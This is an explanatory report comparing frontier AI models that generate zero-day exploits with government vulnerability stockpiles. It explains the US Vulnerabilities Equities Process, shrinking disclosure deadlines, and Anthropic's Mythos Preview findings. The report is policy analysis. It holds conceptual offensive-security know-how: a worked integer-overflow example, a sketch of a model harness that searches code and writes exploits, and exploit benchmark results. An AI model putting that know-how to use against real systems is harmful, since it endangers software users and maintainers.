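# Frontier AI models as sources of zero-day exploits, compared with government stockpiles and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

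## Secret software flaws, exploit stockpiles and model weights

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another person's messages or taking control of their computer. Intelligence agencies, police forces and armies look for flaws, and sometimes keep one secret so that they can continue to use it. The United States government uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), to decide which flaws to keep secret and which to report to the software's maker. Finding a flaw in well-tested software used to take scarce experts a long time. In 2026, frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, began to find flaws in large numbers. The best known of these models is Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic. A copy of such a model resembles a government's stockpile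 of secret flaws in some ways and differs from it in others.

### One flaw from discovery to repair

In this invented example, a messaging app uses a free image library, maintained by volunteers, to draw previews of pictures. The library reads a picture's width and height from the file, multiplies them, and reserves that many bytes of memory. It stores the product as a 32-bit number, which cannot go above 4,294,967,295; anything larger starts again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. If a file gives a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537, the library therefore reserves 65,536 bytes when it needs more than four billion. It then copies the picture's data past the end of the reserved space and overwrites whatever is stored there.

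That mistake is the vulnerability. On its own, it may only crash the app. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of the flaw. Here, it is a picture whose data overwrite the neighbouring memory so that the app starts to carry out the attacker's instructions. Writing the exploit is separate from finding the flaw, and can be harder. Phones also confine each app to its own compartment, so an attacker who wants to control the whole phone needs another flaw to get out of the app, and has to join the pieces into an "exploit chain".

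Until the volunteers learn of the mistake, no patch exists and the flaw is a zero-day, a term also used for an exploit for such a flaw. The person who finds the flaw can tell the volunteers (disclosure) or keep it secret in order to use it (retention).

Suppose the finder reports the flaw, and the volunteers publish a patch on day 40. No phone is safer yet, because the app's maker still has to put the corrected library into the app. That takes until day 60, and a particular user installs the update on day 75. Willis (2025), of Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls the wait between the library's patch and the app's update the "upstream patch gap", and notes that the flaw is fixed for users only when they install the update. Between day 40 and day 75, this user's phone has an n-day, a flaw that is publicly known but still unpatched on many machines.

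Attackers compare the old code with the new to see what the volunteers changed and work back to the mistake. This used to take some time and skill. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models have shortened this work so much that Project Zero now treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, which she calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". This is a planning assumption, and she gives no measurements for it. If it is roughly right, the user in the example may be in more danger during the 35 days after the patch than during the 40 days before it, when few people knew of the flaw.

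### Coordinated disclosure and the 90-day deadline

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to the maker in private and holding back the details while the maker repairs it. The awkward part has always been how long to wait. Project Zero's researchers spent more than a decade letting makers choose the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), in a set of answers about its policy that the team last revised in July 2025. (The team uses "coordinated disclosure" for that older, open-ended practice. Most people now use it for reporting with a deadline as well.)

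Project Zero set a deadline of 90 days from the report, after which it published the details even if no patch existed. It had growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying many of the flaws that its own researchers reported. A maker can take its time only if nobody besides the maker and the finder knows about the flaw. Because of rediscovery, a second party's independent discovery of a flaw that someone already holds, every week of delay is a risk to users.

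Makers mostly met the deadline. By the end of July 2025, Project Zero had tracked 2,131 flaws under the deadline and had published only 95 of them before a patch reached users. Flaws reported by others may be fixed more slowly than these figures suggest, since Project Zero has Google's backing and acknowledges that some makers prioritize its reports. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) publicly lists current deadlines. For example, a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026 has a deadline of 28 January 2027.

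Ninety days became the customary deadline, and Anthropic adopted it for flaws that its models find in other people's software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a reporting policy for that company. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero will keep the 90-day deadline for now, then cut it to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team has also dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for users to install a patch. Under the old rule, the details of the image flaw, patched on day 40, would have come out on day 70. They would come out on day 90 under the present rule, day 60 under the February rule, and day 30 under the 2028 rule, which is ten days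 before the volunteers finish the patch.

Anthropic's new disclosure limits, which apply to reports made from 1 January 2027, are 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day window suited a time when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. Different models can increasingly find the same flaw, and Anthropic reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though it gives no rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* similarly reports that the company's reward programme for bug reports now receives 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023. Google does not compare this with the total number of reports, so the figure doesn't show how much more likely any single flaw is to be rediscovered.

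The two organisations disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Silvanovich thinks that holding back details then gives users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can get them from the patch. Anthropic still intends to wait, but for 30 days instead of the previous 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also lets a maker who is making progress ask for 14 more days, which would be just about enough for the volunteers in the example. For a flaw that attackers are already using, the target is seven days.

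The burden of shorter deadlines falls largely on people like those volunteers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, warned in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The team's older answer to that worry was that turning one of its reports into a real attack took substantial further work, and that anyone able to do it could have found a flaw of their own. The first point weakens as exploits become easier to write. The remaining argument is that if attackers are likely to rediscover the flaw anyway, keeping it secret protects users less than it did.

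### Why governments keep flaws, and who bears the risk

An agency that retains the image flaw doesn't report it to the vendor, so the disclosure deadline never starts to run. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) give the usual reasons why governments run offensive operations on computer networks: to protect themselves from foreign threats, steal secrets and disrupt adversaries. They write that the United States was among the earliest and most prolific governments to run such operations, partly using zero-days.

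Intelligence gathering is the least visible of these uses. A picture carrying an exploit, sent to a foreign official's phone, could let an agency read that official's messages until someone notices. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, argues in ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* that a state with a model like Mythos Preview would want it mainly for this, and for gaining a hidden foothold in networks before a conflict starts. An attack that drew attention would waste the advantage. Police forces have a narrower need to open seized phones, or to read messages on the device itself because encryption hides them in transit. Armies want to damage systems or shut them down. Michael Sulmeyer, formerly the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy, describes the attack on the satellite company Viasat in the same interview as in some sense the opening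 shot of the war between Russia and Ukraine, but adds that the attackers did not really build on it.

The foreign official and the agency's own citizens use the same messaging app, so the agency cannot have the library repaired for its citizens without also repairing it for the official. If a criminal gang rediscovers the flaw, or somebody steals the exploit, hospitals and banks at home are as exposed as the ministry abroad. Officials call an agency's stake in the choice an "equity", and the VEP is named for the weighing of these equities. An agency's stake may be in collecting intelligence or in defending civilian networks, but even the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main hacking agency, wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous, according to Healey and Daniel.

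A single flaw can do a great deal of damage. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls working on an investment bank's security team in January 2003, when a self-spreading program called SQL Slammer hit networks worldwide. The bank disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched. Slammer used an n-day for which Microsoft had issued a patch about six months earlier. If an agency had kept that flaw secret, the bank would have had no patch to install.

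The flaws and exploits that a government or its contractor holds undisclosed for later use make up its stockpile.

### What it takes to run a model

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are in effect the model, and they are stored in one or more files that someone can copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the size of frontier weights in the terabytes. A thief who copies them avoids paying for the computing used in training, which for GPT-4, a leading model of the time, came to $78 million according to an estimate RAND cited.

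According to RAND, a thief who has copied a model's weights needs only hardware and the model's architecture to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND cited a running cost of less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), but that figure is for 2024 models and doesn't show how much a long search through a large program would cost.

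Ordinary customers don't have access to the weights. They send requests to the company's servers, where the company can refuse a request or investigate whoever sent it. The company can't see how someone uses a private copy. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and RAND notes that guarding particular copies no longer has any value once a model is public.

Hardware and architecture are enough to get answers out of a model, but finding zero-days with it also requires surrounding software, which engineers call a harness. For the image library, a harness would give the model the source files, let it build the library and feed it malformed pictures, record the crashes, and send the promising ones back for another look. Microsoft has a harness called MDASH that runs several models together. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that MDASH found 16 new flaws in the networking code of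 Windows, four of them critical.

The searcher also needs the target's code. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source library, but vendors release most commercial programs only in compiled form, which is hard for people to read. A searcher without the source has to reconstruct what the program does. Microsoft has the source code for Windows, so its results from searching Windows are a poor guide to what an outsider could find with the same tools.

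Skilled people also still matter. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the word "candidates" for the crashes and suspected flaws that Anthropic's models produce, and outside security firms sort through these before a report goes to a maintainer. An attacker could do less checking, since some of it exists to spare maintainers false alarms. Someone who wants a single working exploit can try each candidate on their own copy of the app and discard the failures. They would still need to know which target is worth attacking and what to do once inside.

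A model that can keep finding new flaws and writing exploits becomes a zero-day generator when combined with the software and computing power to run it. The weights are one part of this system, and most thieves would find them the hardest part to make themselves.

### A list of secrets and a means of making more

Each exploit in a stockpile relies on a secret flaw, and a patch can make it useless. Once the volunteers repair the image library, the agency's exploit stops working on each phone that gets the update, and the agency cannot restore it. Its other exploits still work until someone finds and patches the flaws they use.

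A patch reduces the value of a model that generates exploits much less than it reduces the value of a stockpiled exploit. Whoever holds the model can run it on the next version of the library or on a different library. The patch even helps them, because the model can compare the old code with the new and write an exploit that works against everyone who has not yet updated. How long this could continue depends on how many flaws software contains and how fast defenders, using similar models, remove them.

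Governments have always been able to produce more exploits by employing experts to find software flaws. A team of experts takes years to assemble and cannot be copied the way a model's weights can. If someone steals a copy of the weights, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

When a government no longer wants to keep a flaw secret, it can tell the software's maker, and the danger begins to shrink. There is no equivalent remedy for a model that generates exploits, because publishing its weights would give defenders and every attacker the same tool for finding flaws.

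An official deciding whether to report the image flaw can ask who uses the library, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what the agency would lose by reporting it. Nobody can answer those questions about flaws that a model has yet to find. Governments wrote their rules for secrets they could examine one at a time, and whether those rules suit a model that can find new flaws depends first on how the rules work.

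## How the US government decides whether to keep or disclose a flaw

Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, agencies that want to use a flaw must make their case to agencies that have to protect people from it. The process was secret for its first four years, and the government did not publish the current rules until 2017.

### From a classified policy to a public charter

*Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (Willcockson, 2021) traces the VEP to a 2008 directive from President George W. Bush's administration, which told several departments to draw up a joint plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American information systems. The agencies finished a written policy in February 2010. The U.S. government (2015) later released a redacted copy to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had sued for it, and a fuller copy followed in early 2016.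 According to the policy, the government previously had no common way of handling vulnerabilities. The policy covered flaws discovered by agencies or their contractors and those reported to the government by companies and foreign allies.

For about three years, most agencies didn't follow the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the journalist Kim Zetter for Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the NSA reviewed the flaws it found, but that the reviews stayed inside the agency and never reached the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy.

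The public learned of the process because of Heartbleed, a flaw in a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. Researchers announced Heartbleed in April 2014, two years after the flaw entered the code. Bloomberg News then reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this. To support the denial, it revealed that the government had a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws, and that the process favoured disclosure.

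Daniel followed with a post on the White House website listing nine questions that officials asked about a flaw. They included how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and whether it could use the flaw briefly before disclosing it. He also wrote that there were "no hard and fast rules", so outsiders could not tell from the list how officials combined these considerations.

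The pressure for more detail grew in 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the NSA's hacking tools. On 15 November 2017, the White House released new rules, the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), commonly called the VEP charter. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as the first Trump administration's response to demands for transparency after the leaks. The charter's stated priority is the public's interest in cybersecurity. Agencies are to disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding interest in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. According to Zero Day, the 2010 policy had put more emphasis on the government's own interests.

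### From submission to decision

Under the White House charter, a flaw must go into the Vulnerabilities Equities Process if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the first policy took effect. Agencies may submit older flaws but don't have to. A flaw counts as publicly known if the software's maker is aware of it or if information about it is publicly available. N-days are therefore outside the process, even when millions of people have yet to install the patch.

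The image flaw meets both conditions, so the NSA submits a description of it, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to disclose or retain it. The NSA must do this as soon as practicable, but within no fixed number of days, although every later deadline depends on this submission.

The submission goes to the VEP's executive secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat circulates the papers and keeps the records, but it doesn't make the decision. In this case, the NSA is therefore both asking to keep the flaw and handling the request.

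The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. They then have five business days to claim an equity, which means explaining how disclosure or retention would affect their work, and to accept or oppose the recommendation. For example, the NSA might want to keep the flaw so that it can read a foreign official's messages. The FBI might support it because the same exploit could help in criminal investigations. The Department of Homeland Security might object because doctors and emergency workers use the messaging app.

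Those agencies and the secretariat now have seven business days to settle the matter among themselves. If they fail, they put options to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can meet sooner in an emergency. Ten departments and agencies have seats:

- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence
- the Treasury
- the State Department
- the Justice Department, including the FBI
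- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Department of Energy
- the Department of Defense, including the NSA and the military's Cyber Command
- the Department of Commerce
- the Central Intelligence Agency

Other agencies can join when a flaw affects them. An NSC staff official serves as VEP director and makes sure the agencies follow the process. This oversight is meant to prevent another lapse like the one before 2014.

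The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. The result of a vote is preliminary, and an agency with an equity has five business days to contest it. The dispute then goes up through the NSC's ordinary committees, where more senior officials settle disagreements between departments.

When the agencies disagree about a flaw, these deadlines mean the volunteers might not hear of it until about nine weeks after the NSA submitted it. Notification, responses and discussion take up to 13 business days. If the board has just met, the flaw may wait about 20 more for the next meeting. The agencies on the losing side then have five days to contest the vote, and the charter allows seven for disclosure, where possible. An appeal would add however long the NSC's committees took. If the agencies all agree at the start, the wait could be under three weeks.

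The board has options between full disclosure and complete secrecy. It can warn selected organisations or give them protective advice without describing the flaw, or restrict how agencies may use it. It can also inform the maker by "indirect means". Zero Day notes that the charter doesn't explain this phrase.

If the government decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it normally tells the maker. If the maker ignores the report or does not treat it urgently enough, the agency must inform the secretariat, and the government may then take other steps to protect users. The charter sets no deadline like Project Zero's.

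If the government retains a flaw, the board reviews it every year until the government discloses it or it becomes publicly known or is fixed in some other way. When the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting a retained flaw, the agencies have one business day to decide whether to disclose it. This deadline protects users only if the government notices the attacks, and a spy agency that had found the same flaw would try to hide them.

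### The questions the agencies ask

An annex to the charter groups the considerations into four kinds of equity: defensive, operational (intelligence, law enforcement and military use), commercial and international. The table lists the main questions for each, with invented answers for the image flaw.

| Heading | Main questions | The image flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive: threat | Who uses the product, and how widely? How many versions have the flaw? Would attackers use it if they knew of it? | People use the app all over the world, and every version has the flaw. Criminals and foreign spies would both want it. |
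| Defensive: vulnerability | What access does an attacker need? Can the flaw do harm on its own? How likely are others to find or acquire it? | Sending a picture is enough to reach the app, though taking over the phone needs a further flaw. The library's source code is public, so others could find the mistake. |
| Defensive: impact | How much do users depend on the product's security? How bad are the consequences? Will enough people install a patch to outweigh what attackers learn from it? | An attacker could read private messages. Most users would update within weeks, but attackers could study the patch in the meantime. |
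| Defensive: mitigation | Can users protect themselves without a patch? Will the maker produce one? Could defenders detect an attack? | Turning off picture previews would help. The volunteers would probably write a patch. Few defenders would notice a malicious picture. |
| Operational: value | Does the flaw help to collect intelligence or evidence, or support military operations? How well does it work? | It would give the NSA a foreign official's messages, and it works reliably. |
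| Operational: impact | Does it work against high-priority targets? Are there other ways to get the same benefit? Would disclosure reveal sources or methods? | The official is a priority. The NSA has another way to get some of the same messages, but it is slower. |
| Commercial | What would happen to relations with industry if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out? | The American company that makes the app would be angry, and might cooperate less in future. |
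| International | What would happen to foreign relations if that knowledge came out? | Ministers in allied countries use the app too. |

Given these answers, disclosure looks like the better choice, because the flaw endangers a lot of people, a patch is feasible, and the NSA has another source. The government could easily decide the other way about a flaw in an old industrial controller that is now used only in one hostile state's weapons plants. Hardly any Americans would gain from a patch, the controller's maker might never write one, and the NSA would lose a source it couldn't replace.

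The charter assigns no weights to the questions, so two boards could give the same answers and still decide differently. Some answers are also hard to get. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to judge the risk from a flaw in its own products. It may know how many direct customers run a piece of code, but it can't easily count the medical devices and banking machines that other companies have built it into. The volunteers behind the image library would know even less about who uses their code, because anyone can copy it without telling them.

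Disclosure can leave people who never update worse off, and the charter accounts for this by including a question about what attackers learn from a patch. This is a fair reason to consider whether a patch will reach users. It is a weaker reason to keep a flaw secret when the flaw is in a phone app that updates itself than when it is in equipment that owners rarely update.

### Flaws that never reach the board

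The most criticised exclusion from review covers flaws that an agency has agreed not to disclose. The agency may have bought such a flaw from a seller under a non-disclosure agreement, or received it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding.

Sellers have a commercial reason to ask for such terms. According to Zero Day, a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers. The exemption therefore covers some of the flaws that several parties are most likely to have already. Other people are likely to get the image flaw if the NSA buys it from a broker who plans to sell it again, yet the board may never consider the case. If the NSA had found the flaw itself, the board would have to ask how likely anyone else was to acquire it.

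An earlier case shows how an agency could use a flaw without submitting it for review. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party to open an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then announced that it would not submit the method for review. It said it had not bought the rights to the technical details and didn't know enough about the flaw to make a review possible. It therefore could not give Apple the information needed to repair the flaw.

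The usual defence of these terms is that refusing them would not get the flaws fixed. A seller who feared disclosure would go to another customer, and an ally would stop sharing what it found. The software's maker would still not know about the flaw, and the United States would lose the use of it. This argument seems right for a foreign partner with plenty of other ways to use its secrets. It is less convincing for sellers, because the US government is a large enough buyer to bargain and could pay more for the right to review and disclose flaws.

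Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair, and every board member learns how many each agency has excluded, but the public does not.

The other exclusions are easier to defend. The charter exempts flaws that government researchers find while defending networks and intend to report promptly, because a board doesn't need to approve a report that is already planned. It also leaves out poor configuration and products that have no security features by design, since a maker often has no single mistake to patch. With these exclusions, an agency could report many flaws to makers without any of them appearing in a count of VEP disclosures.

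### What the published numbers leave out

The best-known figure comes from the NSA, which said in October 2015 that it had historically disclosed more than 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. The rest included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA told them and others it kept for national security reasons.

The 91 percent figure comes without a total, so the number of retained flaws could be ten or a thousand. It covers the NSA's own review, which for several years stood in for the interagency process, and excludes products that Americans neither make nor use. It also doesn't show when flaws were disclosed, so the NSA could use a flaw for five years before disclosing it and still count it among the 91 percent. The figure counts all flaws equally, though one retained flaw in a popular phone may matter more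 than fifty disclosed flaws in obscure programs.

The first actual count of disclosures came out in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden published the one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which he had received from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to the appendix, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the VEP in fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). It disclosed 29 of them after their first review. The board had decided to keep the other ten in earlier years and then reconsidered.

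The government must have held at least those ten reviewed flaws when the fiscal year began, plus any it went on holding. The document leaves out how many flaws were reviewed, retained or exempt, how long the ten had been secret, and why the government changed its mind about them. The reason matters because giving up a flaw would be evidence of rediscovery if the government had caught someone else using it, but not if the flaw had merely stopped being useful.

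The two figures cannot establish how many flaws the government retained that year, because the document omits the total and the NSA's percentage covers different flaws from a different period. If the 29 disclosed flaws were 91 percent of those that agencies submitted for the first time that year, the total would have been about 32, with three retained. At three a year, the government would need more than three years to accumulate the ten that it later released. If the real disclosure rate were 50 percent, it would have retained 29 in that one year. The document does not rule out either rate.

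Thirty-nine is a small number for professional bug-hunters. Project Zero has averaged more than 190 a year over roughly eleven years. The VEP count leaves out exempt flaws and those agencies reported by other routes, so it doesn't measure how many flaws the government found. But it suggests that the board had few enough disclosures to discuss each one. In a 2016 study at Columbia University, Jason Healey estimated that the government's stockpile was also small, in the dozens rather than the hundreds or thousands.

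The ODNI was also supposed to publish how many of the 39 flaws the makers had patched. It reported that the number was unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Yet the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to notice when the maker fails to act. Makers usually announce their patches, so someone with the list of 39 could probably have checked most of them in a few days.

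No count for any year after 2023 seems to be public, although figures for 2024 were due during 2025. According to Zero Day, the office should also have produced public appendices for the years back to 2018, but had released only the one for 2023.

### Policy, law and secrecy

Critics have objected from the start that the VEP is executive policy, which a president can change without Congress. According to Willcockson, two former White House cybersecurity officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, argued after the 2014 post that officials were using its criteria at their own discretion. They wanted the government to put the criteria in a more permanent form that would outlast an administration. Willcockson goes further and proposes a statute under which experts in vulnerability reporting would design the process and disclosure to the maker would be the default.

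In early 2025, after the administration had promised more offensive hacking, Healey told Zero Day he could easily imagine the default changing. Instead of disclosing a flaw unless there was a reason to keep it secret, agencies would need a reason to disclose it. That would end the charter's preference for disclosure, though the agencies could go on using the same forms, board and deadlines.

In May 2017, malicious software called WannaCry spread around the world using EternalBlue, an exploit that had leaked from the NSA. Within days, Senators Brian Schatz and Ron Johnson and several colleagues from both parties introduced the PATCH Act (short for Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking). The bill would have established a review board by law, chaired by the Department of Homeland Security, and required regular reports to Congress. Putting a mainly defensive department in charge would have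 addressed criticism of the NSA's central role in the process. The bill never got out of committee, and the White House published its own charter six months after the bill was introduced.

Congress passed a narrower reporting requirement in December 2019. Under section 3316a of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director of National Intelligence must send the congressional intelligence committees an annual classified report on how many flaws agencies submitted to the VEP, how many they disclosed, and how many they excluded, by category. The committees should be able to see how large the agreement loophole is. An unclassified appendix must state how many flaws were disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. An amendment in March 2022 required the director to publish the appendix.

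The law also requires an intelligence agency to tell the committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit. This provision does not expressly cover a change in how the board weighs submitted flaws, which is the change Healey feared.

Officials can change a policy faster than Congress can amend a statute, and a 2017 law would have locked in that year's definitions and deadlines. But agencies largely ignored the 2010 policy for three years without breaking any law, and a statute would have given Congress and the courts something to enforce. Even a statute wouldn't have guaranteed compliance. An existing law requires the ODNI to publish figures, but the office has done so only once, and it left out one of the two required numbers.

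The other long-running complaint is secrecy. When the 2010 policy became public, civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody outside them provided oversight. The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, welcomed the 2017 charter after campaigning for reform. *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) calls what the institute had campaigned to reform a "highly secretive process". The charter disclosed the membership, stages and criteria, but outsiders still can't tell how the board applies them. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public doesn't know how many decisions are unanimous, how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, or how many final decisions follow an appeal.

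Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who released the charter, had earlier run the NSA's main hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) reports that he defended keeping some flaws because they let the government act against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He considered it a vital responsibility of the federal government to weigh that benefit against the risk.

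Joyce's argument is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret. Naming the image library, or even saying that the government holds a flaw in messaging software, could send others looking for it. Publishing annual totals is much less risky. A foreign spy agency probably could not find a particular flaw by learning that the board reviewed 60 last year and split its vote on eight. Schwartz and Knake made a similar distinction, arguing that a minority of decisions had to stay classified but that the public should be able to debate the criteria.

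### The British equities process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published an outline of its own process in November 2018, which also starts from a presumption of disclosure. Each flaw goes to a panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps the public and businesses defend themselves. Harder cases go to a more senior board. The criteria cover whether anyone can fix or reduce the problem, how much the agencies need the flaw, and how much risk it creates for Britain and its allies. The agencies review each decision to retain a flaw at least once a year. The process exempts flaws that a partner country has already put through a similar process and flaws in products that their makers no longer support. Fewer civilian departments take part than in the United States, where the Treasury and the Department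 of Commerce have permanent seats. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge independent of the agencies, oversees the British process, while the American charter has no equivalent.

### The charter in 2026

The government does not seem to have published a revised charter in 2025 or 2026. The 2017 text still refers to offices that no longer exist, such as that of White House cybersecurity coordinator, which the first Trump administration abolished in 2018. Healey and Daniel were still calling for changes in September 2026, because they expect AI to produce far more flaws than the process was built for. Since officials can change the policy without a public announcement, the 2017 text may no longer describe exactly what the agencies do.

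The government has opened a separate channel for flaws that AI models find. In July 2026, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and open-source projects can coordinate fixing vulnerabilities. The Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) manage it under an executive order on AI. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, AI developers and infrastructure companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and sends the flaws to software makers through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University.

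Gold Eagle exists to get flaws repaired, but it could still overlap with the VEP, which chooses between repairing flaws and using them. If an AI company reports the image flaw to Gold Eagle before anyone has told the volunteers, the government knows about a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known, which meets the charter's test for review. The exclusion for flaws that researchers intend to report promptly might cover it. If so, the board would have nothing to decide, and only Gold Eagle's own rules could prevent an agency from using the flaw in the meantime.

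## How many flaws frontier models find, and whether the supply runs out

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings from its models' searches of open-source software, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That is nearly a thousand times the 39 flaws the US government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. However, officials had reviewed each of those 39, while many of Anthropic's findings were model reports that no person had yet checked.

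Finding a flaw, confirming it, exploiting it, and succeeding against a live target are separate achievements. Confirming a flaw means reproducing the fault and establishing that it matters for security. Succeeding against a live target means breaking into a system that its owners are defending. A model could find the faulty multiplication in the image library, crash the library with a test picture, and write a picture that takes over the messaging app on a test machine, without getting into the foreign official's phone.

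### How a model searches a program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method that Anthropic's researchers use. They put a program and its source code on a system cut off from the internet and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, identifies a possible flaw, and runs the program to test it. It repeats this until it gives up or writes a report with a demonstration of the flaw.

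Many copies of the model work at once. To divide the work, the model first ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets data from the internet gets a 5. In the image library, the code that reads a picture's width and height would come near the top. Each copy then takes a different file, so hundreds of copies are less likely to report the same flaw. Another copy reads the reports and filters out the trivial ones.

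Memory errors like the image flaw are the easiest to confirm, because a standard testing tool detects when a program touches memory it shouldn't. The tool doesn't detect logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, so someone has to work out what the program was supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly for this reason, and their very low rate of false alarms may not hold for other kinds of flaw.

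The model can also work on compiled programs. It reconstructs plausible source code, searches that code for flaws, and checks possible flaws against the original program. The team reports finding flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems this way, but as of April the vendors had not patched them and the team had given no details.

### What Mythos Preview found and exploited

The best-known result is about exploiting flaws that had already been found. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found them in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues asked each model to turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

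The 181 are successful attempts, and several may use the same flaw. The test used a stand-in for one part of Firefox, without the sandbox that confines a web page or the browser's other defences, so an attacker would need more flaws to take over someone's computer. The comparison still shows a large improvement between two models from the same company, since both faced the same test.

Another of Anthropic's tests covers about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. It grades the worst crash a model can cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got no higher than level 3, which it reached once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and reached level 5 on ten fully patched targets.

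A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at a few hundred dollars each. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take control of it. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Mythos Preview went further with FreeBSD, a related operating system, finding a 17-year-old flaw in its file-sharing server and writing an exploit that lets anyone on the internet take complete control of the machine. It did this with no human help after the first request. This was an unusually easy case because the usual protections against this type of error happened not to apply to that piece of code.

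The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, was harder to exploit. The model found many flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of defence. It wrote exploits, however, that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, it did this by chaining two to four flaws.

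Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws (n-days) from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published exploitation guides, so a test on old flaws can measure memory as well as skill. The researchers reply that the model has written equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

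Outsiders couldn't check that reply in April because software makers had patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports so that it can later show it already had them. The researchers acknowledge that a fingerprint doesn't prove anything about a document's contents.

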